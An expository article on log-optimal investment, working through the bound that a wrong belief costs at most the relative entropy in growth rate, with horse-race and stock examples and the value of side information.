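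Cover and Thomas point out that the Kuhn-Tucker conditions also keep the expected share of wealth in each asset the same over a period. The share in asset i starts at b*_i and ends at b*_i X_i/S*, which has expected value b*_i. An investor with half his wealth in the stock that doubles or halves has two thirds of his wealth there after a rise and one third after a fall, which averages to one half. In a horse race, the share on a horse ends at 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so the average is the horse's chance of winning.

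### What the ratio limits

The condition applies to the average of a ratio, not the ratio of two averages. With equal chances, an investor who puts everything in the stock has 1.25 coins on average after one period, against 1.125 for one who splits his wealth. But the first investor's wealth divided by the second's is 4/3 when the stock rises and 2/3 when it falls, so the ratio averages 1. The first investor gains when the second is also doing well, and dividing by S* reduces the weight of those gains.

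If a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, it can exceed 10 at most one time in ten. The ratio of a rival's wealth to the log-optimal investor's is such a quantity, so the rival is unlikely to take a large lead. Cover and Thomas show that the bound also holds over many periods, so the rival has at most one chance in ten of ever being ten times as rich as the log-optimal investor.

A rival can still beat the log-optimal investor by a small margin most of the time. In one of Cover and Thomas's examples, one asset always keeps its value and the other pays 1/(1 − ε) with probability 1 − ε and nothing otherwise. The log-optimal investor holds only the safe asset. If ε is one per cent, a rival who puts all his money in the risky one beats him by about one per cent 99 times in 100, but loses everything in the remaining case.

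Cover and Thomas give a curious strategy for an investor who only wants to be ahead after one period. He first exchanges his coin, in a fair bet, for a random amount spread evenly between 0 and 2 coins, and then invests log-optimally. No opponent then has more than an even chance of matching or beating him, even if the opponent also makes a fair bet first. This again follows from the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which ensure that the opponent's wealth ratio w averages at most 1. A number drawn evenly between 0 and 2 falls below w with probability at most w/2, so the opponent's overall chance is at most 1/2.

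All these averages use the distribution for which b* is optimal, so the best portfolio for Q has these guarantees if outcomes follow Q but may not if they follow P.

### The proof

An investor believes Q and holds b_Q, the log-optimal portfolio for Q, with wealth factor S_Q. Let b_P be the log-optimal portfolio for P, with wealth factor S_P. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of a list of price ratios x under P and Q. If prices vary continuously, these are densities and the sums below are integrals. The bound holds trivially if D(P||Q) is infinite, so suppose it is finite.

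The growth loss is the difference between two expected logarithms under P, which is the expected logarithm of a ratio:

ΔW = E_P log S_P − E_P log S_Q = E_P log( S_P/S_Q ).

Now multiply the ratio by q/p and by p/q. This changes nothing, but the logarithm then splits into two parts:

ΔW = E_P log( (S_P/S_Q) × (q/p) ) + E_P log( p/q ).

The last term is D(P||Q) by definition. What remains is to show that the other term is never positive. By Jensen's inequality,

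E_P log( (S_P/S_Q) × (q/p) ) ≤ log E_P( (S_P/S_Q) × (q/p) ).

To average under P is to weight each outcome by p(x). That weight cancels the p in the denominator and leaves q as the weight:

E_P( (S_P/S_Q) × (q/p) ) = Σ q(x) S_P(x)/S_Q(x) ≤ E_Q( S_P/S_Q ).

The sum runs over the outcomes that P allows. It can fall short of the full average under Q if Q also allows others.

The average on the right is taken as if the investor's belief were true. If outcomes followed Q, his portfolio b_Q would be log-optimal, and b_P would be one more rival. By the Kuhn-Tucker conditions for b_Q, the expected ratio is at most 1, and its logarithm is at most 0. Therefore

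ΔW ≤ D(P||Q).

The same argument works with any other portfolio in place of b_P, so when outcomes follow P, no portfolio can outgrow b_Q by more than D(P||Q) per period. The optimality of b_P is needed only for the other half of the theorem, ΔW ≥ 0.

The upper bound requires the investor to have optimised correctly for his false belief. A small error in the optimisation raises the bound only slightly. If some rival's expected ratio under Q can reach 1.01 instead of 1, the same steps give a bound of D(P||Q) + log 1.01, an increase of 0.014 bits. A large error can reduce growth by any amount, even if the investor's belief is exactly right.

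Nothing in the argument is peculiar to money. Rivoire and Leibler carry it over to populations, with types of organism in place of assets.

### Outcomes the investor thinks impossible

The proof divides by S_Q and by q(x), so both must be positive for every outcome that P allows. The Kuhn-Tucker conditions ensure that S_Q is positive with probability one under Q, because otherwise some other portfolio would have an infinite expected ratio to S_Q under Q, which the conditions rule out. But S_Q may still be zero with positive probability under P, the true distribution. For example, an investor who is certain that a company cannot fail may put everything into it, and will lose everything if it does fail.

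Absolute continuity of P with respect to Q fills the gap in the proof, and it holds whenever D(P||Q) is finite. Ruin then has probability zero under P as well as under Q, and p/q is finite on every outcome that can occur. Q may still give positive probability to outcomes that never happen, because they only add to the full average under Q, which cannot exceed 1.

Absolute continuity also ensures that each belief has a single growth loss. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* proves that a log-optimal portfolio always exists, and that if there are several, they all have the same wealth factor with probability one. For an investor who believes Q, that means probability one under Q. If he is certain that two shares always move together, every way of dividing his money between them looks equally good to him. But if one of them can in fact collapse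 on its own, his growth rate depends on how he divides the money. D(P||Q) is then infinite, so the theorem sets no limit on his loss, whichever division he chooses. When P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, all the portfolios that are log-optimal under Q grow at the same rate in reality.

### When the loss equals the bound

Jensen's inequality holds with equality only if the quantity inside the logarithm is the same number in every outcome that P allows. The loss can therefore reach a finite bound only if S_P/S_Q is a constant multiple of p/q. The expected wealth ratio under Q must also equal 1, and this forces the constant to be 1. So the loss equals D(P||Q) exactly when

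S_P(x)/S_Q(x) = p(x)/q(x) for every outcome x that P allows.

If the investor gives an outcome half its true probability, the better-informed investor must end up exactly twice as rich as him when that outcome happens. The condition also requires that, for every asset in b_P, the ratio of its return to b_Q's return have an expected value of exactly 1 under Q, so the better-informed investor can't own anything that would be strictly worth avoiding if Q were true.

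In a horse race the wealth ratio is p(x)o(x)/(q(x)o(x)), which always satisfies the condition. Cash and the stock that doubles or halves satisfy it over a range of beliefs. Let p be the chance that the stock doubles, and suppose the best portfolio holds both assets. Write r_1 for p divided by the wealth factor after a doubling, and r_2 for 1 − p divided by the wealth factor after a halving. The Kuhn-Tucker conditions are then

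r_1 + r_2 = 1 (for cash),

2r_1 + ½r_2 = 1 (for the stock).

The solution is r_1 = 1/3 and r_2 = 2/3, whatever p is. The best wealth factors are therefore 3p after a doubling and 1.5(1 − p) after a halving. Since the wealth factor after a doubling is also 1 + b, the best share in the stock is

b = 3p − 1.

This formula applies when p lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Below that range the investor should hold only cash, and above it only the stock. Within the range, the market is equivalent to a horse race with fair odds of 3 for a doubling and 1.5 for a halving. Two investors who assign probabilities p and q to a doubling therefore have wealth factors in the ratio p/q after a doubling and (1 − p)/(1 − q) after a halving, as the equality condition requires.

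If the true chance is 0.5 but the investor believes it is 0.6, he puts 80 per cent of his wealth in the stock instead of 50.

| | Stock doubles | Stock halves |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Assumed probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Wealth factor with 50 per cent in the stock | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Wealth factor with 80 per cent in the stock | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| First wealth factor divided by second | 0.833 | 1.25 |
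| True probability divided by assumed | 0.833 | 1.25 |

His growth rate is ½ log 1.8 + ½ log 0.6, or 0.0555 bits per period. The best possible rate is 0.0850, so he loses 0.0294 bits per period. The relative entropy is ½ log(0.5/0.6) + ½ log(0.5/0.4), also 0.0294 bits. The last two rows of the table agree, so the quantity inside the logarithm in the proof is 1 in both outcomes. Jensen's inequality therefore holds with equality. The expected wealth ratio under Q is 0.6 × 0.833 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1. If the stock doubles in 50 of the next 100 periods, this investor ends with about 47 coins for each one he started with, and the investor who knew the true chance ends with about 361.

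He will probably be more disappointed than you would expect from these figures, because if his belief were true, his portfolio would grow by 0.214 bits per period, nearly four times its actual rate. The growth loss doesn't include most of this shortfall, since even knowing the true probabilities would not have given him that growth.

*Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* (Harremoës, 2017) shows the growth loss on a plot of growth rate against the true chance p. The growth rate of any fixed portfolio is a straight line, because an average is linear in the probabilities. The best growth rate at each p is the highest of these lines at that point, so it forms a curve that bends upwards. The line for the portfolio that is optimal for q touches this curve at q. When the true chance is p, the growth loss is the vertical gap at p between the curve and that line.

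Relative entropy is the same kind of gap for the curve of negative entropy, −H(P). In the market of cash and stock, the two curves differ only by a straight line between 1/3 and 2/3, so the gaps are equal there. Outside that range the growth curve is straight, so there is no gap between two points on the same straight section. For example, an investor who believes the probability is 0.9 would like to put 170 per cent of his wealth in the stock. Since he can't borrow, he puts in 100 per cent, as he would if he believed it was 2/3. If the true probability is 1/2, he loses 0.085 bits, while the relative entropy is 0.737.

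Harremoës proves that a market with finitely many possible price lists can match the bound for all beliefs only if it is essentially a horse race. He assumes only that the growth loss is zero just when P and Q are the same, which looks like a much weaker condition. If an asset keeps some value under two of the price lists, and no portfolio of the other assets always does at least as well, then holding that asset alone is the best choice for a whole interval of probabilities for the two lists. Two people whose beliefs both lie in the interval hold the same portfolio, so neither loses anything if the other is right. The condition rules out such intervals, so each useful asset must pay off in only one outcome. The growth loss then equals relative entropy by the argument for races.

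One of Harremoës's examples has two stocks and no cash. When either stock doubles, the other halves. The best portfolio mixes them if the probability that the second stock doubles is between 1/5 and 4/5, and otherwise holds just one. This range is wider than with cash and a single stock, but it still excludes the most confident beliefs. Continuous-time trading avoids the difficulty in another way, and *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) proves an exact equality for that case.

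### The growth rate as a relative entropy

At fair odds, the best growth rate in a horse race is D(P||R), the relative entropy of the true distribution P from the bookmaker's distribution R. A stock market has no bookmaker, but Barron and Cover mention a result by Móri that replaces R with the set of distributions under which no asset has an expected price ratio above 1, so that no investment is profitable on average. The best growth rate is the smallest relative entropy of P from any distribution in this set.

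With cash and the stock that doubles or halves, these are the distributions in which the stock doubles with probability at most 1/3. If the true probability is 1/2, the closest of them has probability 1/3, and the relative entropy is ½ log(3/2) + ½ log(3/4) = ½ log(9/8), or 0.085 bits, the growth rate found earlier.

The steps that prove the main theorem also show why the growth rate can't be higher. Take any distribution G from this set. Since no asset has an expected price ratio above 1 under G, neither does any portfolio, so E_G(S_P) ≤ 1. Inserting the ratio of the probabilities under G and P, splitting off the relative entropy and applying Jensen's inequality then gives

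E_P log S_P ≤ log E_G( S_P ) + D(P||G) ≤ D(P||G).

If the best portfolio holds some cash, the distribution with probabilities p(x)/S_P(x) gives equality. These probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3 in the example, and the Kuhn-Tucker conditions for cash ensure that they always add up to 1. Barron and Cover state the result without the condition that the best portfolio holds cash, but it is necessary. In the two-horse race without a pocket, even the best split loses money, so the growth rate is negative and cannot equal a relative entropy, which is never negative.

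### A tighter bound

D(P||Q) reflects every difference between the two distributions, including some that have no bearing on the choice of portfolio. If every price doubles, all investors become twice as rich and the ratio of their fortunes stays the same. An investor can therefore be badly wrong about the general level of prices without losing any growth, provided he is right about how the assets perform relative to one another.

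Barron and Cover remove this part of the error by dividing each X_i by the sum of all of them. The division doesn't change the wealth ratio S_P/S_Q, so the proof still holds with the distributions of the divided lists in place of P and Q. The new bound is never larger than the old one, because discarding part of the data can't increase the relative entropy between two distributions.

Suppose a market has two shares and no cash. The market rises or falls by a fifth with equal chances, and independently of this, one share does ten per cent better than the other. If an investor thinks the market rises nine times in ten, but is right about everything else, the relative entropy between the true distribution and his is 0.737 bits. After the division his distribution is correct, so the new bound and his actual loss are both zero. If he could also hold cash, the level of share prices would matter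 to his choice, and the division would no longer remove his mistake.

### The textbook version and another proof

In the second edition of their textbook (2006), Cover and Thomas give the theorem in chapter 16, "Information Theory and Portfolio Theory". The Kuhn-Tucker conditions are Theorem 16.2.1, the limit on the expected wealth ratio is Theorem 16.2.2, and the bound for wrong beliefs is Theorem 16.4.1. In the first edition (1991), they treat the stock market in chapter 15, with the Kuhn-Tucker conditions in section 15.2 and side information in section 15.4.

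The proof in the textbook's second edition follows the same steps as the article's, but with a different emphasis. Barron and Cover take the Kuhn-Tucker conditions from earlier work, while the textbook derives them by moving a little wealth, as above. The article is more careful about zeros. It restricts the average to outcomes where S_Q and both densities are positive, and shows that these have probability one under P. The textbook divides by the densities without comment. The textbook also states only the upper bound and uses it mainly to prove the theorem on side information, whereas Barron and Cover call the result for wrong distributions "central to our results".

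Barron and Cover mention another proof, from a 1984 technical report by Cover, which uses "money ratio tests and Stein's lemma". That proof is for the theorem on side information, but the same idea works for wrong distributions. Suppose a statistician has to decide whether outcomes follow P or Q, and watches two investors, one holding the best portfolio for P and the other holding the best for Q. After n independent periods, she divides the first investor's wealth by the second's.

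If P is true, this ratio grows roughly like 2^(nΔW). If Q is true, the Kuhn-Tucker conditions for b_Q imply that its expected value is at most 1, so it exceeds a given t > 0 with probability at most 1/t. The statistician chooses P whenever the ratio is above 2^(n(ΔW − δ)), for some small δ > 0. If P is true, she will almost certainly choose it when n is large. If Q is true, she will wrongly choose P with probability at most 2^(−n(ΔW − δ)).

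By Stein's lemma, if a test reliably recognises P, its chance of wrongly choosing P when Q is true can't shrink faster than about 2^(−nD(P||Q)). If ΔW were larger than D(P||Q), the statistician could compare two bank balances and beat this limit by choosing a small enough δ.

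## Markets where the loss is smaller than the bound

A horse race is the only market in which the growth loss equals the relative entropy for every pair of beliefs. In other markets, a badly wrong belief can reduce growth only slightly.

### A limit on stakes

A market has cash and a stock that doubles or halves with equal chances. An investor who can't borrow and is overconfident enough to put everything in the stock loses 0.085 bits of growth per period. Greater overconfidence doesn't increase this loss, because he can't invest any more. If he thinks the stock has an 80% chance of doubling, the relative entropy is 0.322 bits, nearly four times his loss.

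With that belief he would like to put 140 per cent of his wealth in the stock. Suppose a lender offers him the extra 40 coins for every 100 he owns, free of interest. His wealth multiplies by 2.4 when the stock doubles and by 0.3 when it halves, so his growth rate is −0.237 bits and his loss is 0.322 bits, exactly the bound. After 50 doublings and 50 halvings he has less than a ten-millionth of his money left, whereas without the loan he would still have all of it. If the stock really does double eight times in ten, however, the borrowing limit lowers his best growth rate from 0.663 bits to 0.6.

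Barron and Cover's proof uses two inequalities, and the borrowing limit makes both strict. The mistaken investor holds no cash, while the better-informed investor keeps half his wealth in it. Under the mistaken investor's belief Q, cash returns on average only 0.8 coins for each coin his portfolio returns. The expected ratio of the better-informed investor's wealth to the mistaken investor's is therefore 0.9 under Q instead of 1, which accounts for 0.152 bits of the gap between the loss and the bound. Jensen's inequality accounts for the other 0.085 bits.

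Markets also often prevent a bettor from betting against an event. In *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026) work out what a single bet is worth under this restriction when the market takes no cut. If the bettor's probability is above the market's, his highest expected growth rate is the relative entropy between the two. If it is below, he stakes nothing and expects no growth, although the relative entropy is still positive.

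As a result, some very large errors in the probabilities don't reduce growth. Suppose a horse wins three races in ten, and a bettor can only back it at even money or hold cash. He should stake nothing. If he gives the horse one chance in a hundred, he also stakes nothing and loses no growth, though the relative entropy is 1.12 bits. If he thinks the horse can't win, the relative entropy is infinite and he still loses no growth. A gambler who thinks a possible event is impossible and stakes everything against it is ruined when it happens, but this bettor can't bet against the horse.

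### Errors that leave the portfolio unchanged

An error can be harmless even when stakes are unlimited. Suppose the stock can also stay flat, so that its price ratio is 2, 1 or 1/2.

| | Doubles | Flat | Halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Assumed probability | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When the stock is flat, every portfolio of cash and stock keeps its value, so the probability of a flat period does not affect which portfolio is best. The choice depends only on how often the stock doubles when it moves. This is half the time under both distributions, so both lead to an even split between cash and stock. The growth loss is therefore zero, while the relative entropy is 0.322 bits.

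The investor's wealth still grows more slowly than he expects, at 0.042 bits per period instead of 0.068, because the stock moves less often than he thinks and he has fewer chances to rebalance. Knowing the true probabilities would not have raised his growth rate.

The relative entropy here has two parts. One measures the error about whether the stock moves, and the other measures the error about its direction when it does:

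D(P||Q) = D(whether it moves) + P(it moves) × D(direction, given that it moves).

Only the second part can reduce growth. If the investor changes his assumed probabilities to 0.48, 0.2 and 0.32, he thinks that 60 per cent of moves are doublings. He puts 80 per cent of his wealth in the stock and loses 0.015 bits per period, which is all of the second part. The bound is 0.337 bits because it still includes 0.322 bits from the first part. In continuous trading the gap between the bound and the loss can be far greater, since any error about a stock's volatility makes the relative entropy infinite, even if it reduces growth only slightly.

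Barron and Cover describe a market in which an investor's beliefs about the risky stock don't affect the best portfolio. One stock always keeps its value, and the other falls to either half or three quarters of its price, with equal probability. Since the second stock loses value either way, the best portfolio holds none of it, whatever probabilities the investor gives the two falls. If he gives the larger fall a probability of 0.9, the relative-entropy bound on his lost growth is 0.737 bits, but he loses no growth.

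Harremoës (2015), in *Proper Scoring and Sufficiency*, points to a similar puzzle in physics. Some information is worth no energy, even though the energy that someone can extract from a system near a heat bath is proportional to a relative entropy. For example, when a blue gas mixes with a yellow gas that differs from it only in colour, the mixing destroys one bit of information about each molecule but wastes no usable energy, because nobody can extract energy from a difference in colour alone.

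### When the track takes a cut

When the track takes a cut, cancelling bets are a poor way to hold money back. With two horses that each pay 1.8 for 1, a gambler who puts half a coin on each gets back 0.9 of a coin whichever wins. He does better to keep some cash, and has to decide how much, and which horses to back. Kelly's rule answers both questions:

1. Rank the horses by p(x)o(x), the average return on a coin staked on horse x.
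2. Starting from no horses and adding them in that order, divide 1 minus the sum of their probabilities by 1 minus the sum of their reciprocal odds. The smallest positive result is c, the share of wealth to keep in cash.
3. Stake p(x) − c/o(x) on each horse for which this is positive, and nothing on the others.

Long (2026), in *Single-Event Multinomial Full Kelly via Implicit State Positions*, treats the gambler's cash as an implicit stake on every horse. A share c of his wealth kept in cash pays c whichever horse wins, just as a stake of c/o(x) on each horse x would. He backs a horse only if p(x)o(x) is greater than c, and adds enough to bring his total stake on it, including the implicit one, up to p(x), the stake in ordinary proportional betting. His wealth multiplies by p(x)o(x) if a backed horse wins and by c otherwise.

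*Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model* (Ferguson and Gilstein, 1985) applies the rule to four horses with winning chances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, which pay 7, 4, 2 and 6 for 1. Their average returns are 1.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, so they are already in order from highest to lowest. The ratio in the second step starts at 1, falls to 0.933 with one horse and 0.824 with two, then rises with three. The gambler keeps 82.4 per cent of his wealth in cash, stakes 8.2 per cent on the first horse and 9.4 per cent on the second, and bets nothing on the other two, including the favourite.

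Kelly noticed that the rule can recommend a bet with a negative expected gain. If the odds on the favourite rise from 2 to 2.1, a coin staked on it returns 0.84 on average, which is above the cash share of 0.824. The gambler should then stake 3.6 per cent of his wealth on the favourite. This bet loses 16 per cent on average, but it pays when his other two bets have failed, and a given gain raises the logarithm of his wealth more when he is poorer.

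At the original odds, the gambler can misjudge the two unbacked horses without losing growth, as long as he gets their combined chance right and neither looks good enough to back. If he gives them probabilities of 0.37 and 0.13 instead of the true 0.4 and 0.1, his stakes are the same. The relative entropy is 0.007 bits, but the loss is zero.

When two equally matched horses each pay 1.8 for 1, a one-coin bet on either returns 0.9 coins on average. A gambler who knows this bets nothing, because the rule is to bet only if some horse returns more than one coin on average per coin bet. The table shows the results for gamblers with other beliefs, in bits per race.

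| Believed chance that a wins | Share of wealth staked on a | Growth loss | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.65 | 21.25 per cent | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| 0.80 | 55 per cent | 0.313 | 0.322 |
| 0.90 | 77.5 per cent | 0.728 | 0.737 |

A gambler who puts horse a's chance of winning between 4/9 and 5/9 loses no growth, because neither horse seems worth backing. Above 5/9, the loss stays 0.009 bits below the bound, however extreme the belief. The 0.009 bits are the relative entropy for a belief of exactly 5/9, which is the price of horse a at odds of 1.8. They are also the growth a well-informed gambler could earn if he could bet against horse a at that price. The track doesn't offer that bet, so he earns nothing, and the mistaken gambler has that much less growth to lose. The track's cut therefore removes much of the loss from small errors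 but little of the loss from large ones, whereas the borrowing limit in the stock market protects only investors with extreme beliefs.

Even with the cut, some small errors reduce growth. If horse a's true probability of winning is 0.65, the gambler who believes it is 0.54 still bets nothing and misses 0.027 bits of growth per race, compared with a bound of 0.036 bits.

Charges alone don't make the loss smaller than the bound. In a horse race with trading fees, the loss still equals D(P||Q) if the investor has to keep all his money in the race, though Iyengar and Cover warn that this doesn't extend to general markets. The loss also equals the bound at odds of 1.8 if the gambler must bet all his money, so a belief of 0.54 reduces his growth by the full 0.005 bits. But he is much worse off, since even the correct stakes lose a tenth of his wealth in every race.

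### Errors about the market as a whole

Barron and Cover's sharper bound, which uses only relative returns, removes one kind of harmless error from the calculation. Write X̃ for the list of price ratios divided by their sum, and P̃ and Q̃ for its true and assumed distributions. Then

ΔW(P, Q) ≤ D(P̃||Q̃).

Errors about the market as a whole don't add to the loss, because its rises and falls affect every portfolio alike. The investor can even be wrong about whether a share does better in booms or in slumps, as long as he is right about how often it outperforms the others overall. The currency he uses to measure prices doesn't matter either, because an exchange rate multiplies every price by the same factor.

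Suppose a market has two shares and no cash. In each period one share, chosen by a fair coin toss, doubles relative to the general level of prices and the other halves. Independently, the general level rises or falls by a fifth with equal chances. An investor thinks the general level rises with probability 0.9 and the first share doubles with probability 0.6. He therefore puts two thirds of his wealth in the first share, when half would be best. The original bound is 0.766 bits, of which 0.737 come from his error about the general level. The sharper bound is 0.029 bits, exactly what he loses.

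In a market with cash, the division discards no information, because the returns relative to cash determine the original returns. So the bound for the stock that is sometimes flat stays at 0.322 bits, even though the loss is zero.

### The forecast and the decision

A more general way to tighten the bound is to consider every belief for which the investor's portfolio would be best. The theorem applies to each of them, so the loss is at most the relative entropy of P from the closest one. The investor who believes 0.8 and can't borrow holds only the stock, as he would if he believed 2/3. The relative entropy for a belief of 2/3 is 0.085 bits, which is his actual loss. With the stock that is sometimes flat, the investor's portfolio is best under the true probabilities, so the tightened bound is zero. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* also compares the true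 distribution with one that would justify the portfolio held, whatever the investor's stated forecast. In the race at 1.8 for 1, the bound stays at 0.068, above the actual loss, because only a belief of 0.65 justifies a stake of 21.25 per cent.

D(P||Q) measures the error in a forecast, but only the part of that error that changes a decision reduces growth. A better forecast is therefore worth paying for only if it could lead the investor to a different portfolio. A gambler who is sure that horse a's chance of winning lies between 4/9 and 5/9 has no reason to pay for a more exact figure while the track offers odds of 1.8.

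If the track starts paying 2 for 1, the loss from the belief of 0.54 is the full 0.005 bits, and if a lender appears, the loss from the belief of 0.8 rises from 0.085 to 0.322 bits. The relative entropy is the largest loss that a given error can cause in any market, because a bookmaker could always produce that loss by offering a race with one horse for each possible outcome. A forecaster who doesn't know what bets her readers will face therefore has good reason to judge her forecasts by relative entropy, even if most readers will lose less.

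## Side information, and trusting it too much

Barron and Cover's second theorem bounds the growth an investor can gain from side information Y. This could be a world event, the behaviour of a related market or a record of past prices, as long as the investor sees it before choosing a portfolio.

### What a signal is worth

The theorem follows from the one about wrong distributions. An investor who ignores Y holds the portfolio that is best for P_X, the distribution of returns over all periods. P_X is correct as a long-run average, but in a period when the signal is y, returns follow the conditional distribution P_{X|y}. For that period, P_{X|y} is the true distribution and P_X is the assumed one, so the investor loses between 0 and D(P_{X|y}||P_X). Averaging over the signals gives

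0 ≤ W(X|Y) − W(X) ≤ Σ p(y) D(P_{X|y}||P_X) = I(X;Y).

Here W(X|Y) is the growth rate of an investor who uses Y optimally, and W(X) is the best growth rate without it. The average on the right is the mutual information I(X;Y), which measures how far the signal typically moves the probabilities. It is zero if the signal is independent of the returns. When the outcomes are discrete, it also equals H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which the signal reduces the entropy of the outcome.

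Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the signal, so the answer to a yes-or-no question can add at most one bit per period to the growth rate in any market, however volatile. Suppose eight equally matched horses each pay 8 for 1. A gambler with no information breaks even by betting an eighth of his wealth on each. If he learns which half of the field contains the winner, he can double his money by spreading it evenly over those four horses. With two more such answers before he bets, he knows the winner and can multiply his money by eight.

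The gain equals the bound in this race and in any other where the gambler stakes everything, because his loss from ignoring each signal y is exactly D(P_{X|y}||P_X). *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) proves that no strategy can gain more, since betting in proportion to the conditional probabilities is best after each signal.

In other markets, a signal can add less to the growth rate than its mutual information. For example, an investor might divide money between cash and the stock that doubles or halves with equal chances, while an informant predicts the stock's next move.

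| How often the informant is right | Mutual information | Growth gained |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 80 per cent | 0.278 | 0.215 |
| Always | 1 | 0.415 |

With the weakest tip, the investor holds some cash and some stock whatever he hears, and as long as he holds both, the market is equivalent to a horse race. With the better tips, he would like to borrow after good news and bet against the stock after bad news. He can do neither, so part of the information is wasted.

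In a market described by Barron and Cover, one stock keeps its value and the other always falls by one of two equally likely amounts. An investor who learns the amount in advance receives one bit of information, but his growth rate doesn't change because he would hold only the first stock either way.

### A tip that is right 80 per cent of the time

Suppose two equally matched horses race at even money, and the noisy private wire of Kelly's gambler names the winner 80 per cent of the time. A gambler who believes it is right with probability x stakes a share x of his wealth on the named horse and 1 − x on the other. His growth rate is

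0.8 log(2x) + 0.2 log(2(1 − x)).

The table shows the results in bits per race.

| Believed reliability | Wealth factor if the tip is right | Wealth factor if it is wrong | Growth rate | Growth loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.278 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.078 |
| 0.80 (true) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.278 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.202 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.02 | −0.340 | 0.618 |
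| 1 | 2 | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |

If 80 of the next 100 tips are right, a gambler who believes the wire is 80 per cent reliable turns one coin into about 235 million. One who believes it is 95 per cent reliable ends with about 200 coins, and one who believes 99 per cent ends with less than a ten-billionth of a coin. A gambler who believes 65 per cent is also off by 15 points, but loses well under half as much growth as the one who believes 95. Anyone whose estimate is between 50 per cent, which would make the wire useless, and 80 per cent still makes money. A gambler whose estimate is above about 96.4 per cent loses money and would do better to ignore the tips.

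Kemp and Bettencourt (2022), in *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments*, give the general formula. If the odds match the horses' overall chances of winning, and the gambler believes the distribution Q_{X|y} after signal y, then

growth rate = I(X;Y) − Σ p(y) D(P_{X|y}||Q_{X|y}).

This applies the comparison with the bookmaker from the section on horse races to each signal separately. The bookmaker sets the same odds whatever the signal, so his average error is the first term, I(X;Y). The gambler's average error is the second term, and his wealth grows only if his error is smaller than the bookmaker's. In the table, the first term is always 0.278 and the last column gives the second. If the odds don't match the overall chances, the bookmaker's error about those chances adds to the growth rate.

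### "Information never hurts"

Barron and Cover sum up the left-hand side of their theorem as "Information never hurts". In the theorem, W(X|Y) is the growth rate of a gambler who responds to each signal in the best possible way. He can always ignore the signal, so having it can't lower his best growth rate. The theorem doesn't cover the gambler who believes 99 per cent, because he responds badly to the signal, and he would be better off without the wire.

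The principle also holds for gamblers who aren't trying to maximise growth. *Multivariate Rényi divergences characterise betting games with multiple lotteries* (2026) considers risk-averse gamblers with different risk preferences, and the guaranteed sum each would accept in place of a game. Side information raises that sum, again provided the gambler bets optimally.

It also holds only on average. A gambler who gives the wire the right weight still loses 60 per cent of his wealth whenever it is wrong, whereas one without a wire would have lost nothing. If the bookmaker also hears the tip, and cuts the odds on the named horse to 1.25 while raising those on the other to 5, the correctly informed gambler only breaks even.

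A high average return can hide the damage from too much trust. In *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling*, Hirono and Hidaka (2018) propose a quantity called efficacy to measure how effectively a gambler uses side information. In the even-money race, it is the average factor by which his wealth multiplies. It equals 1 for anyone who ignores the tips, and Hirono and Hidaka suggest that an observer could use it to detect a gambler with inside information. It may work for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to how well he uses the information, because it is 1.36 for the gambler who trusts the wire correctly and 1.59 for the one who believes it is right 99 per cent of the time and is going broke.

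### Tips with nothing behind them

In the worst case, the signal is unrelated to the outcome. In *Lautum Information*, Palomar and Verdú (2008) calculated what a gambler loses by treating such a signal as informative. The loss is again an average relative entropy, but with the two distributions in the opposite order, because the connection the gambler believes in is now the false one. They called this quantity lautum information. *Lautum* is "mutual" spelled backwards and also Latin for "elegant".

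If the gambler thinks the wire is right 80 per cent of the time, he gains 0.278 bits per race if his estimate is correct and loses 0.322 if the sender is only guessing. Palomar and Verdú found that the possible loss is at least as large as the possible gain in many common cases, including this one, but not all. If the gambler thinks the signal is infallible, the possible loss is infinite.

This matters to a gambler who isn't sure how reliable his tips are. Suppose each tip is equally likely to come from an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time or from someone who guesses. If the gambler treats every tip as the expert's, his wealth shrinks by 0.022 bits per race on average. Overall, the tips are right 65 per cent of the time, and if he bets accordingly, his wealth grows by 0.066 bits per race.

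In a stock market, these quantities are only upper limits on the loss, and the actual loss may be much smaller. Suppose an investor in the market of cash and stock does not borrow and thinks the informant is right 99 per cent of the time. He holds only stock after good news and only cash after bad news. He would do the same if he believed the figure was 80 per cent, so if 80 per cent is correct, his overconfidence loses him nothing. If the informant is guessing, the investor loses 0.085 bits per period compared with keeping half his wealth in each.

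### Forgetting how likely the event was

A gambler who knows exactly how reliable his informant is can also trust a tip too much. The best stake depends on the probability that the named horse wins, given that the informant named it. This probability equals the informant's reliability only when the horses are equally matched. Hirono and Hidaka's formula for the best stake therefore uses both the informant's reliability and the horse's chance of winning before the tip.

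Suppose an outsider wins one race in a hundred and pays 100 for 1, while its only rival pays 1.01. An informant is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever horse wins. He names the outsider in about 21 races out of a hundred, but it wins only 3.9 per cent of those races, because the rival wins so often overall. If the gambler stakes 80 per cent of his wealth on whichever horse the informant names and the rest on the other, he loses 0.641 bits per race. Used properly, the tips would add 0.012 bits per race.

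The same mistake is mild when the horses are closer in ability. If the favourite wins six races in ten at even money, a gambler who always stakes 80 per cent on the named horse grows at 0.278 bits per race instead of the best possible 0.297.

### Unequal growth

Kemp and Bettencourt use their formula to study inequality. In their model, each person receives private signals about a shared environment, bets on what will happen and reinvests the proceeds. One person's wealth can grow faster than another's because his signals are more informative or because he judges them better.

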